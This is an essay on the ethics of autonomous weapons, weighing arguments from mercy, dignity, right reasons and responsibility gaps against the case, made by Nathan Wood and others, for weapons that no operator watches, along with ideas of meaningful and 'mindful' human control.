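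If the crew fails, the army can shrink the area the gun covers, add an operator, or require approval for each shot. If none of these is acceptable, because drones arrive too fast and people cannot recognise the errors in eight seconds, the army should stop counting the operator as a safeguard and decide whether to use the gun as if nobody were watching it. Using it might be reasonable over an empty perimeter with no friendly aircraft in the air, but not beside a busy helicopter route, where the operator's presence would only make the danger harder to notice.

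## Soldiers who held their fire, and the ethical case for human presence

In a test like the one for the air base's gun, an operator who stops the gun from firing at a genuine target has made an error. Yet soldiers sometimes refuse to fire at such targets, and many people admire them for it. That admiration can't be for their accuracy, because the targets were lawful. Anyone who wants a person involved even where software makes fewer mistakes needs a moral reason, and some of the best-known arguments start from soldiers who chose not to kill when they could have.

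### A girl with a radio

In *Army of None*, his book about autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre recalls a 2004 mission as a US Army Ranger on Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. His sniper team was looking for routes that Taliban fighters used. According to Freethink's *Should war robots have "license to kill?"*, a farmer spotted the soldiers early in the morning, and they expected an attack. Instead, a girl of five or six came towards them with a couple of goats. Drone Wars UK's *Book review* recounts that she walked around them, glancing over often, and that they realised she had a radio and was reporting their position.

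Scharre holds that the law of war allowed his team to shoot her, since anyone who takes part in the fighting is a lawful target at any age. He told a Stanford audience that shooting her was never an option, according to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*. When the soldiers later discussed what else they could have done, nobody suggested shooting her. Sparing her put them in danger, because fighters came soon after she left and a gunfight followed.

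The law may be stricter than Scharre suggests. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) sets out the Red Cross's guidelines on when a civilian becomes a target. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be designed to help one side against the other. Reporting soldiers' position to fighters who are about to attack would probably qualify, even from a child. But under the guidelines, the kind and degree of force must still comply with the rest of the law, and some lawyers take this to mean that soldiers should capture such a person if they safely can. Perhaps these soldiers could have taken the radio. If so, they did what the law required by holding their fire, and a designer could try to program a weapon to do the same.

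A designer could also program a weapon never to fire at small children, which would have saved this girl, but cases that no designer thought of are harder.

### Men who were bathing, smoking or holding up their trousers

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer collects five accounts by soldiers who were reluctant to shoot an enemy caught off guard. The poet Wilfred Owen wrote home about a German who ran towards his men looking so funny that nobody offered to fire. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, would not shoot a man holding up his trousers as he ran. At Anzio in Italy, Raleigh Trevelyan told a soldier to scare off a German wandering across their line of fire, apparently enjoying the sunrise. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu suddenly wanted one too,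 and found he couldn't fire. He asked his corporal to shoot instead, but the corporal also refused.

Robert Graves saw the fifth man, a German, taking a bath about 700 yards away. Graves disliked the idea of shooting him, so he handed the rifle to a sergeant, who killed him.

Walzer thinks all five killings would have been permissible, because soldiers are dangerous as a class and remain liable to attack even when they are washing. He sees those who held their fire as kind, since they did less than the rules of war allowed. But he also thinks their reluctance is central to understanding those rules, because each had stopped seeing the other man as an enemy and saw him as someone much like himself.

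These accounts are weak evidence of how common such mercy is, because the soldiers who wrote them were unusually reflective and several were professional writers. Orwell claimed that this sort of thing happens all the time in wars, and Walzer wonders what evidence he had. Mercy can also endanger other people. Trevelyan's sergeant complained that the German's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

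### A platoon leader who got it wrong

Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives a much less flattering example of human judgement. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

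Ramos nevertheless argues that a human should make the lethal decision in close ground combat. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. In his view, a soldier can work out which, while software can only compare patterns of pixels. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

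Ramos's own case is awkward evidence for this, because he was on the scene, experienced and supported by elite soldiers, and still got it wrong. His sources may also have been less independent than they seemed, because snipers who had heard about the intercepts would have expected to see the enemy, much as the Vincennes's crew expected an F-14. Ramos says that software might have changed the outcome by comparing the sensors' reports and pointing out contradictions. That is a good argument for software that can warn against an attack, but it doesn't show that AI can never replace a soldier's judgement, a stronger claim of his that is partly a prediction about technology.

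He is more persuasive about what happened next, when he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it. A weapon could not have taken responsibility, though an officer who had launched one could have.

### The argument from mercy

Scharre's and Walzer's cases support an argument that doesn't depend on soldiers being accurate:

1. Some attacks that the law permits are ones that a decent person would refuse to make.
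2. Nobody can list all of these beforehand, because what stops the soldier is often something he notices at the time.
3. A person who sees the target can refuse, but a weapon that attacks whatever fits its instructions cannot.
4. Taking the person out therefore removes a protection that the law does not provide.

Christof Heyns (2017), a South African lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, describes this protection as a second threshold. An attack has to be legal, and somebody also has to think it necessary in that case. He mentions Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified Stigler for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety instead.

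The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the strongest reply. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that soldiers also depart from the law in the other direction, killing people they should spare because they are frightened, angry or vengeful. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting or kicking them unnecessarily. A robot has no comrades to avenge, and it can let the other side shoot first because losing it costs only money. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the law or the rules of engagement.

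Heyns accepts much of this. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may fire at once, while a robot could go closer and fire only if attacked. He writes that this could save a great number of lives over many such encounters. The philosopher Larry May considers a related worry that soldiers who think more may act out of revenge. He answers that compassion and other considerations would normally make them shoot less. His answer is plausible for Lussu, who had time and good cover, but less so for a platoon that has just lost someone.

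Arkin's reply is a better argument for adding software than for removing people. Suppose a patrol meets 500 civilians and, to use invented figures, soldiers deciding alone would wrongly shoot 4 per cent, or 20, while software alone would wrongly shoot 2 per cent, or 10. If both had to agree before anyone fired, and their errors were independent, the expected number would be below one. This rule would still allow the soldier to spare a lawful target, and the software could stop him from taking revenge. Asaro similarly argues that a program that outperforms soldiers should advise them and need not have the authority to fire.

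Requiring both would mean that the patrol fails to shoot some real attackers, and the soldier's errors would not be independent of the software's if the soldier had learned to follow it. It also takes time, which a ship under missile attack doesn't have. But the argument about mercy has little force there anyway, because the target is a missile rather than a person.

### The argument from dignity

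Better software could weaken the argument from mercy, for instance by learning to recognise people who are helpless. Other objections would survive any improvement. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) quotes the Red Cross's distinction between objections based on the limits of technology and ethical ones that do not depend on what the technology can do. Dignity belongs with the latter. Asaro and Heyns put it differently, but their shared reasoning is roughly this:

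1. Every person, including an enemy soldier, is owed a human decision about whether his death is necessary.
2. A machine cannot make that decision, because it does not understand what a life is or what it means to end one.
3. A weapon that selects a person by itself therefore treats him as an object to be removed.
4. It wrongs him even if the attack is lawful and hits the right man.

Asaro supports this by comparing war with the justice system, where the right to a fair trial includes the right to question a rule and how it applies to you, and to have another human being listen. A program would not provide that human listener even if it gave better verdicts than judges. Heyns compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty, under which legislators decide in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. He also cites a German court's 2006 decision to strike down a law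 that allowed the defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because shooting it down would violate the dignity of the people on board.

These comparisons are imperfect. A court can take months over the case of a defendant in custody, whereas a soldier may be attacking somebody when the decision to use force has to be made. The passengers on a hijacked airliner, unlike soldiers, have done nothing to make themselves targets. Heyns recognises that a battle is an emergency but thinks somebody must still consider whether force is needed.

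Critics ask why death by a missile or a mine is any more dignified than death by an autonomous weapon. An artillery crew never sees the man it kills, and he has no chance to plead with it. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Russian drones that their operators could not control attacked Zaporizhzhia, using software trained to find fuel canisters. One went off course and killed Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy as they ran for shelter. A stray artillery shell would have killed them just as impersonally.

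Heyns admits that people under attack seldom have a real chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. He thinks the hope still matters, and that a world without it would be bleaker for everyone, including people who are never attacked. He may be right, but his argument is about everyone's sense of security. It less easily explains what was done to the three people in Zaporizhzhia that a shell would not have done.

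In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the strength of the objection that autonomous weapons disrespect their victims depends on whether the robot itself does the killing. If it does, nobody stands in any human relation to the victim, and the objection is strong. If the robot is only a means by which soldiers kill, whether its use shows disrespect depends largely on convention, as it does with mutilating a corpse. Sparrow still favours a prohibition, but on weaker grounds than many campaigners assume. Sharkey (2018) reviews the dignity arguments and concludes that autonomous weapons may well offend against dignity but are not unique in doing so. She advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

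If autonomous weapons turn out to be more accurate than humans, banning them to protect dignity would lead to more civilian deaths. Heyns replies that human rights already forbid torture even where it might save people, and that they protect a dignified life, not mere survival. Civilians who would die because of the ban could fairly object that they have dignity too, and that nobody asked them. Torture also differs from a lawful attack on an armed soldier because it deliberately wrongs someone who is already helpless. The dignity argument seems strong enough to justify losing some military advantage, but not a large and well-proven loss of civilian life.

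### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) shift attention from the person who dies to the one who kills:

1. Someone who kills in war ought to do so for the right reasons, such as the danger that the enemy poses to others.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons at all, because it has no beliefs or desires and nothing matters to it.
3. When a weapon chooses whom to kill, the choice is therefore missing something that morality requires, even if a good soldier would have chosen the same target.

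They illustrate this with a sociopath who joins the army. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, but other people's deaths mean nothing to him. Most of us would be uneasy about deploying him. We would be even more uneasy about a government that made it policy to fill its army with such men, and a government that relied on autonomous weapons would be doing something similar.

A general could answer that a weapon, like a bullet, needs no good reasons of its own, because the person who launched it had reasons. As in Sparrow's dilemma, the argument works only if the weapon's selection counts as its own choice. Purves and colleagues think it does. They accept the odd result that a smart landmine able to tell soldiers from children would face a moral objection that an ordinary landmine would not, because only the smart one chooses whom to kill. They add that the smart mine could still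 be better overall, since it would spare the children.

That concession makes their position more reasonable than a flat prohibition. They treat the missing reasons as a strong objection to autonomous weapons, but one that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh. Their argument also assumes too much of ordinary soldiers, many of whom fire because they are ordered to or because they are scared. The law judges soldiers' actions more than their motives. Putting a person in charge makes it possible, but not certain, that any killing is done for good reasons.

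### The duty not to risk soldiers needlessly

Strawser also made one of the best-known arguments on the other side, in a 2010 defence of armed drones. He proposed that anyone who orders another person to pursue a good goal should not expose that person to potentially lethal risk if a safer means would work as well. A commander who sends a pilot when a drone would do as well therefore needs to justify it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser find an analogous argument for autonomous weapons compelling. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) likewise holds that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing such weapons, and that the case for a ban would have to outweigh them.

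The duty to protect soldiers is hard to deny, and it would be wrong to keep a man in a trench only so that he can be merciful. But a remote operator is already out of the trench. Asaro makes a similar point about fear. A person who controls a weapon from a safe distance has less reason to panic, and still makes the decision. Strawser's principle therefore supports taking the decision away from a person only where distance doesn't protect the operator or where the link fails, both of which have happened in Ukraine.

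His principle also requires that the safer means not violate justice or make the world worse. Critics who argue from mercy and dignity deny that autonomous systems meet those conditions, and the principle can't settle that dispute by itself.

### How near the person must be

People who agree that a human should be present may mean a soldier in the same street, an operator watching a screen or an officer who approved the mission the night before. Different arguments for human presence support different roles among these.

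| Argument | Soldier on the scene | Remote operator watching live | Person who approved the attack in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercy | Yes, if calm enough to notice the person | Yes, if the picture is clear and the link holds | Only for situations foreseen at the time |
| Dignity, according to Asaro | Yes, with enough time and information | Yes, on the same terms | Not if the weapon picks the person |
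| Dignity, according to Heyns | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if a person chose the specific target and the attack follows soon |
| Right reasons | Yes | Yes | Only if that person chose the particular target |

None of the arguments clearly requires a soldier on the scene. Heyns suggests that risking your own life may help to show that killing is necessary, but that would also count against every remotely controlled drone, and he doesn't press the point. Graves hesitated to shoot the bathing German even though he saw him only through a telescopic sight, from 700 yards away. The Past's *War Classics* asks how a drone operator feels on seeing a soldier's last moment of terror, and Walzer's snipers had spared men after seeing less than that. Many operators in Ukraine evidently do see it and strike anyway, so a clear view gives people the chance to be merciful but doesn't make them so.

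A remote operator can miss details that soldiers on the ground see. Scharre's team watched the girl long enough to work out that she had a radio. An operator with a blurred overhead picture might have seen a small figure circling the soldiers and mistaken her for an adult scout.

Deveraux (2026) defends the most distant form of human presence, arguing that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them their missions and decide where and when to use them. That may be enough to satisfy the law in an empty stretch of sea, but it is not enough for mercy, because a designer cannot see the details that might lead a soldier to hold fire, such as a man holding up his trousers.

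Asaro wants an informed and considered human decision in "each and every use of force", and adds that someone who has to approve a stream of targets without time to think may be no better than an automaton. The officer who told +972 Magazine about spending 20 seconds on each name would fail this test despite being a human in the loop. Heyns is less strict. He would allow a weapon to enter a building and attack a particular commander whom a person had identified, if it did so soon after launch. He also thinks that programming plus a power to override could be enough, if events move slowly enough for someone to use that power.

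Heyns's version is easier to apply to real weapons, since no gunner considers each person a shell may kill. But it loses some of the argument's appeal, because an enemy soldier standing beside the commander may die without anyone having thought about him.

### "Mindful" human control

A person can be present without paying attention. Arthur Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, proposes replacing "meaningful" human control with "mindful" control, in which the user is "present, conscious, and undistracted". He complains that a commander can have meaningful control on paper by having a kill switch that nobody ever uses. A mindful user has to pay attention to the target, its surroundings and her own state of mind, including whether she is too tired to decide or inclined to suspect a certain kind of person.

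Holland Michel suggests building some of this into the equipment. For example, the screen might require a user to confirm through other sources that no civilians are nearby before she could approve an autonomous attack. After an accident, investigators would ask whether she had paid attention and whether she had trusted or dismissed the software without thinking.

The compulsory check is the best part of the proposal because it gives the user information that the software may lack, which mindfulness alone does not. Ramos seems to have been attentive, and he consulted several sources before he fired. People also can't stay undistracted on command, because attention declines during long periods of monitoring (the vigilance decrement), and a tired operator may be the last to realise that she shouldn't be deciding.

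Holland Michel also writes that it is impossible to rush a mindful act. If that is right, requiring mindful control would rule out most air defence against missiles, and he doesn't say whether he would accept that. One reader replied to his article that armed forces would bypass mindful control whenever it got in the way. They probably would if it remained only an attitude, but a required check that leaves a record would be harder to skip unnoticed.

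### What killing does to the person who decides

An attentive person may later suffer moral injury, which is damage to someone's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. Jonathan Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, distinguishes it from post-traumatic stress disorder, which centres on fear. Moral injury is marked more by guilt, shame and loss of trust, and can contribute to addiction and suicide.

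Scharre observes that if machines did the killing, fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury, which gives defenders of autonomous weapons a humane argument. Yet he thinks somebody ought to bear the burden of killing, and asks what sort of people we would be if we handed it to machines.

Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts that autonomous weapons would spare soldiers the distress of killing. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Someone who launches a weapon that then kills a family may feel much the same, even though the weapon chose the target. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named their bomb-disposal robots and sometimes held funerals for them, so a crew might well feel implicated in what its weapon did. Having no say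 in the killing could even make that distress worse.

Alexander presents this as a theoretical exploration. The nearest evidence comes from drone crews, who still decide whether to fire. One study he cites found no significant difference in rates of mental-health diagnoses, including depression and post-traumatic stress, between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft. A review found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. A former commander of a US drone base said the war was 18 inches away, the distance to the screen, rather than 8,000 miles. These findings suggest that distance alone doesn't protect people. They can't show what would happen to someone who only sets a weapon's limits and never sees it strike.

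If presence does injure people, requiring it needs a better justification than the idea that somebody ought to feel bad. Making soldiers suffer so that the rest of society keeps a clear conscience would show little respect for their dignity. Michael Robillard and Strawser argue that a society exploits soldiers when it leaves hard moral choices to people who are not equipped to make them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think this increases the duty to choose soldiers who can make such decisions, though a country short of recruits may find that difficult. They do not conclude that machines should fight instead.

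A stronger justification is that the prospect of having killed someone makes people hesitate, as Lussu did when he saw the Austrian light a cigarette. This can prevent a killing only if they have time to hesitate and the authority to refuse. An officer who must approve a name every 20 seconds has neither in practice, but may still spend years thinking about the people on the list.

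## The proposal to permit weapons that nobody watches

*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, by Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends weapons with a human off the loop. Wood concludes, roughly, that an officer who approves a name every 20 seconds may have less control over the killing than a commander who launches a weapon she cannot call back. He rejects only the claim that off-the-loop weapons are wrong because nobody controls them. He doesn't recommend such weapons, and he expects law and morality to rule out some of them and many uses of others.

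### What "control" might require

Wood accepts that people should use a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If control required someone to direct or oversee each strike as it happened, armies could not use long-range artillery, anti-tank mines or missiles that guide themselves after launch.
2. These weapons are not inherently wrong, so control cannot require that.
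3. A person controls a weapon if she understands it well enough to foresee what it will do, and can set limits that keep it close to what she intends.
4. She can do this before launch.
5. A weapon that nobody watches can therefore be under meaningful human control.

Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "firing loop", in which a weapon follows its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people define those rules. He wants people in the policy loop, and thinks that requiring them in the firing loop as well amounts to an undeclared ban on autonomous weapons.

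| What control might require | Weapon that searches with nobody watching | Weapons that armies already use |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can stop it until it hits | No | Not a shell or a mine |
| Someone chose the particular target | No | Usually for a guided missile, but not for a mine |
| Someone knows exactly who will be hurt | No | Seldom, as when a soldier throws a grenade into a building |
| The weapon itself responds to moral reasons | No | No |
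| Someone who understands the weapon limited its use | Yes, if she did it well | Yes, on the same condition |

The first step of Wood's argument does not defeat every stricter standard. He is right that requiring a power to intervene until the last second is too much, since a gunner can't intervene after firing. But Article 36 asked for a person who knows about the target area and starts each attack by a positive action, and an artillery crew can do both. A rule that someone must choose the particular target, or the particular place to hit, would allow most artillery and still exclude a weapon that roams in search of trucks. Wood replies that "individual attack" is hard to define, because the law of war can treat a whole operation as one attack and some warheads scatter bomblets that each land in a different place. That is a fair objection to the wording, but lawyers could write a rule that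 avoids the problem.

Anti-tank mines are his best example, because nobody chooses which vehicle sets one off. But whether states accept such a weapon depends a lot on its target, and many have banned mines that people set off by stepping on them.

### Keeping the weapon away from bulldozers

The limits Wood has in mind begin with hardware. A weapon that carries one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't reach a city 50 miles away. Commanders then choose where and when the weapon operates, and what it must detect before it attacks.

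His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this keeps it away from building sites, or launches it at night when farmers are at home. She could also add a camera, require matching readings from several sensors, or load a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must never attack.

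Adding sensors prevents fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were independent. Suppose each of three sensors mistakes one bulldozer in ten for a tank. With independent errors, only one bulldozer in 1,000 would fool all three. But a bulldozer is heavy, loud and made of steel, so one that fools the microphone will probably fool the other two. Launching at night is better protection, as long as the commander knows the area, because farmers sometimes work through the night at harvest time.

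In Wood's account, a commander who takes these precautions and still hits a bulldozer had control of the weapon, because she knew the risk and accepted it. He also says that a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun but uses that control criminally. This definition of control makes it easier to blame people, but a commander can meet it without being careful. Governments that permitted every controlled weapon would therefore still need separate rules on how much risk commanders may take.

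Wood is harsher about decision-support systems. He argues that a weapon can extend a commander's will, whereas software that recommends targets tempts people to hand over their judgement. That may well describe the officers who spent 20 seconds on each name. Wood calls this a difference in kind, but it seems to depend on how people work. A commander in a hurry could also hand over her judgement before launching a weapon, by accepting its default settings or having it search whatever area a program recommends.

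### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The best-known objection is that nobody could fairly be blamed when such a weapon does something terrible. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has detected their surrender and kills them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when there is no pilot.

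- **The programmer.** She may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people. If it also learns from experience, it may do things she could neither predict nor control, and blaming her would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commander.** An officer who fires artillery answers for shells that land in the wrong place. But Sparrow thinks a machine that really chooses its own targets differs from a shell that strays, because the officer's orders influence its choice without determining it. The more it chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish her.
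- **The machine.** Punishment has to make someone suffer, and no existing machine can suffer in a way that would matter to a victim's family. If engineers built one that could, it would have moral claims of its own, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

Sparrow thinks somebody must be answerable for each death in war, as a minimum of respect for the enemy. Grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and courts can't prosecute war crimes without a defendant. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to a weapon that would typically have this result.

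The machine in Sparrow's example has something like beliefs and desires. He wrote that the cruise missiles and torpedoes of his day raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Wood assumes that nobody will field a weapon that keeps learning during operations, and insists that machines carry out processes and do not make decisions. The two men disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they are mostly discussing different weapons.

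Neither account easily fits a drone with image-recognition software that engineers trained in advance and then froze. The drone has no aims of its own, so the commander seems responsible for it, as she would be for artillery. But nobody can list everything the software might label a tank, so she may be unable to foresee its errors in the way Wood requires.

### Answering for the risk

Most replies to Sparrow start with the commander. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, says that in almost all cases one or more people are plainly responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for what follows. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Marcus Schulzke considers the whole chain of command and argues that a military hierarchy can settle who is responsible for what.

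Sparrow had likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to bear full blame. Simpson and Müller (2016) reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that when a child soldier murders someone, we know that the adults who armed him are to blame. Likewise, anyone who hands a learner the keys to a car and stays at home is responsible if the learner crashes.

This works when the commander was negligent, but less well when she tested the weapon properly and used it within its limits, and it still killed a family. Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame in such a case, and compare it to a bridge that collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. Regulators decide how reliable the bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If they all did their jobs, nobody is to blame for the deaths. In their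 view, a weapon that attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants could be permissible on the same basis.

They set two conditions. The weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. Lowering total deaths isn't enough, as they show with figures from the philosopher James Lenman. If 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, 40 deaths are expected. A policy could cut this to 11 by making nearly everyone safer while raising the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. Those million could fairly object. An autonomous weapon that met the first condition would be different, because it would remove the risk to one side's soldiers and lower the risk to the other side's civilians.

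But the comparison has to cover the whole war. If a weapon halves the risk to civilians in each operation, but the army carries out three times as many operations because it no longer risks its own soldiers, the total risk to civilians rises by half. Civilians would then have good reason to refuse the bargain that Simpson and Müller propose on their behalf.

The law can also hold someone liable without finding anyone at fault. Simpson and Müller write that a drug company may be right to sell a malaria pill that makes one patient in 1,000 hallucinate, and still owe that patient compensation. A state could accept the same liability for every civilian its autonomous weapons kill. That would give it a reason to buy better weapons, and families would not have to prove which officer was careless. But families would not get everything Sparrow thinks they are owed, because the state could pay without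 giving an explanation. The arrangement also depends on the state's cooperation, which UN investigators did not get from the US government over Minab.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to specify what control must involve for people to be fairly held responsible. They adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it was sensitive to reasons, as a phobia is not, and was really her own, which brainwashing rules out.

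For weapons, this becomes two necessary conditions. One, **tracking**, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system would behave differently if the facts changed, for example if children were at the target. Good results alone don't prove that it would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

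The **tracing** condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. If programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but think the army is responsible for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition and there is a responsibility gap. This is a more realistic worry than Sparrow's because it doesn't require a machine that has desires.

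| Case | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| A homing torpedo, fired at a warship in empty water | Met, because nothing else is near enough to hit | Met if the captain knows how it homes and expects to answer for it |
| A loitering munition that hunts for tanks over farmland for two hours | Fails if it would attack a bulldozer just as readily | Fails if only its engineers know this and only the commander expects to answer |
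| A ten-second approval of a building that software proposed | Fails if the operator would approve it even if it had become a school | Fails if she can't judge the software's limits and nobody who can accepts responsibility |

The torpedo passes the test even though nobody steers it and it isn't programmed with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can achieve control by simplifying a system's surroundings, as a city might by giving driverless cars their own lane. In a busy shipping lane, the same torpedo might follow a ferry, and the captain's wish to spare civilians would not change its course once she had fired.

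Wood objects that the tracking condition is too demanding for a machine. He controls his office thermostat even though it doesn't register that a visiting colleague falls ill in the cold. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the people and the surroundings as part of the system, so Wood's precautions, such as launching at night, are ways of meeting their condition. The two sides disagree mainly about how cluttered a place can be before such precautions stop working. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that robots attacking without supervision in an unstructured environment would fail the condition.

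The ten-second approval fails both conditions even though a person is in the loop. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, names Lavender and Maven among the recommendation systems that raise this problem, and explains it with an example from hiring. Herbert, a manager, follows an accredited program's advice to reject an applicant, without knowing that the program is biased against Black women. Blaming him for discrimination would be unfair, he can't explain the program's reasons, and the decision doesn't reveal his own values. The officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine had less excuse, because they knew that some of the names were wrong, though not which ones.

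The account also has awkward results. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon to terrorise a town can satisfy both conditions, since the weapon does what she wants and she knows she is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use. Kozlovski adds that reasons often don't settle a choice. Two conscientious officers might disagree about whether to strike now or wait an hour if waiting would be safer for a nearby family but more dangerous for their own troops. It is unclear what software would have to do to track their reasons.

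### Blaming the nearest person

Sparrow feared that nobody would be to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the wrong person can be blamed instead. Elish coined the term, which compares the nearest operator, who barely controlled the system, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

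Elish's examples are civilian. About two weeks after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a front-page headline blamed it mainly on human error. The operators had shut off pumps that would have helped, but their control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disengaged, and within four and a half minutes the pilots had lost control and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on that aircraft. American news reports nevertheless concentrated on the pilots.

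Certification rules contributed to this. Under them, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can be at fault when the handover goes wrong. By the same reasoning, an air-defence system that gave its operator 15 seconds to veto a launch would be working correctly even if nobody could identify an aircraft in that time. The Army board that wanted to reprimand the Patriot director in 2003 came close to reasoning this way.

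Operators do not always take the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. The admirals and generals who reviewed the Vincennes shootdown largely excused the ship's crew. Elish is writing about how Americans perceive blame, not who is legally liable, although she expects perceptions to influence courts and official reports.

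If nobody watches a weapon, there is at least no operator to blame for failing to veto an attack. Attention would turn to the officer who set the weapon's limits, who probably had more influence over the outcome. She could still become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she could not control, if the manufacturer had hidden a fault from her.

### Judgement earlier in a weapon's life

Wood's policy loop is one form of a wider argument, which Trabucco and Deveraux also make, that people can build their judgement into a weapon long before anyone fires it. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control* (2018) argues that because people write software, it carries out decision processes they have defined, even if a person would decide in a different way. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends the idea to three groups. Developers choose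 the training data and design the screen, commanders set the mission's area, targets and duration, and operators guide the weapon, observe it and break off attacks. According to the essay, operators in some ways have the least control of the three.

That fits the accidents well. Whoever left altitude trends off the big screens of the Vincennes, or failed to update the database entry for the Minab school, did more to cause the deaths than an operator's reflexes. It also supports the essay's recommendation to bring in lawyers while engineers are still choosing the data.

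The claim is weaker for software that learns from examples. The wolf detector learned to look for snow, without anyone programming it to, because the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not. The researchers chose those photographs to test whether people could spot the flaw, but developers can produce the same kind of flaw by accident. The Just Security essay says that commanders needn't be able to code, just as they needn't know the physics of a bullet. But a soldier can learn from practice how far a bullet drops at 500 metres, whereas an image-recognition program may work on a thousand vehicles and fail on the next because of how that vehicle is painted.

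Spreading judgement over many people also makes tracing harder. The essay says that no single actor bears all the responsibility. That is true, but everyone may then assume that somebody else checked. An army could reduce this danger by having testers show a named officer examples of each weapon's errors, then requiring her to sign for its known weaknesses before every mission.

### What each side would have to show

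Defenders of unwatched weapons need evidence that commanders can foresee what the weapons will do. Testers could show a commander 200 scenes containing tanks, buses and bulldozers, ask her which objects the weapon would attack under the limits she had set, and then run it. If it often surprised her, she would not have control in Wood's sense, however carefully she had planned. Rare errors are harder to rule out. Showing that fewer than one attack in 100 goes wrong takes 299 faultless trials, and showing that fewer than one in 1,000 does takes about ten times as many. The trial conditions must also resemble those of the war.

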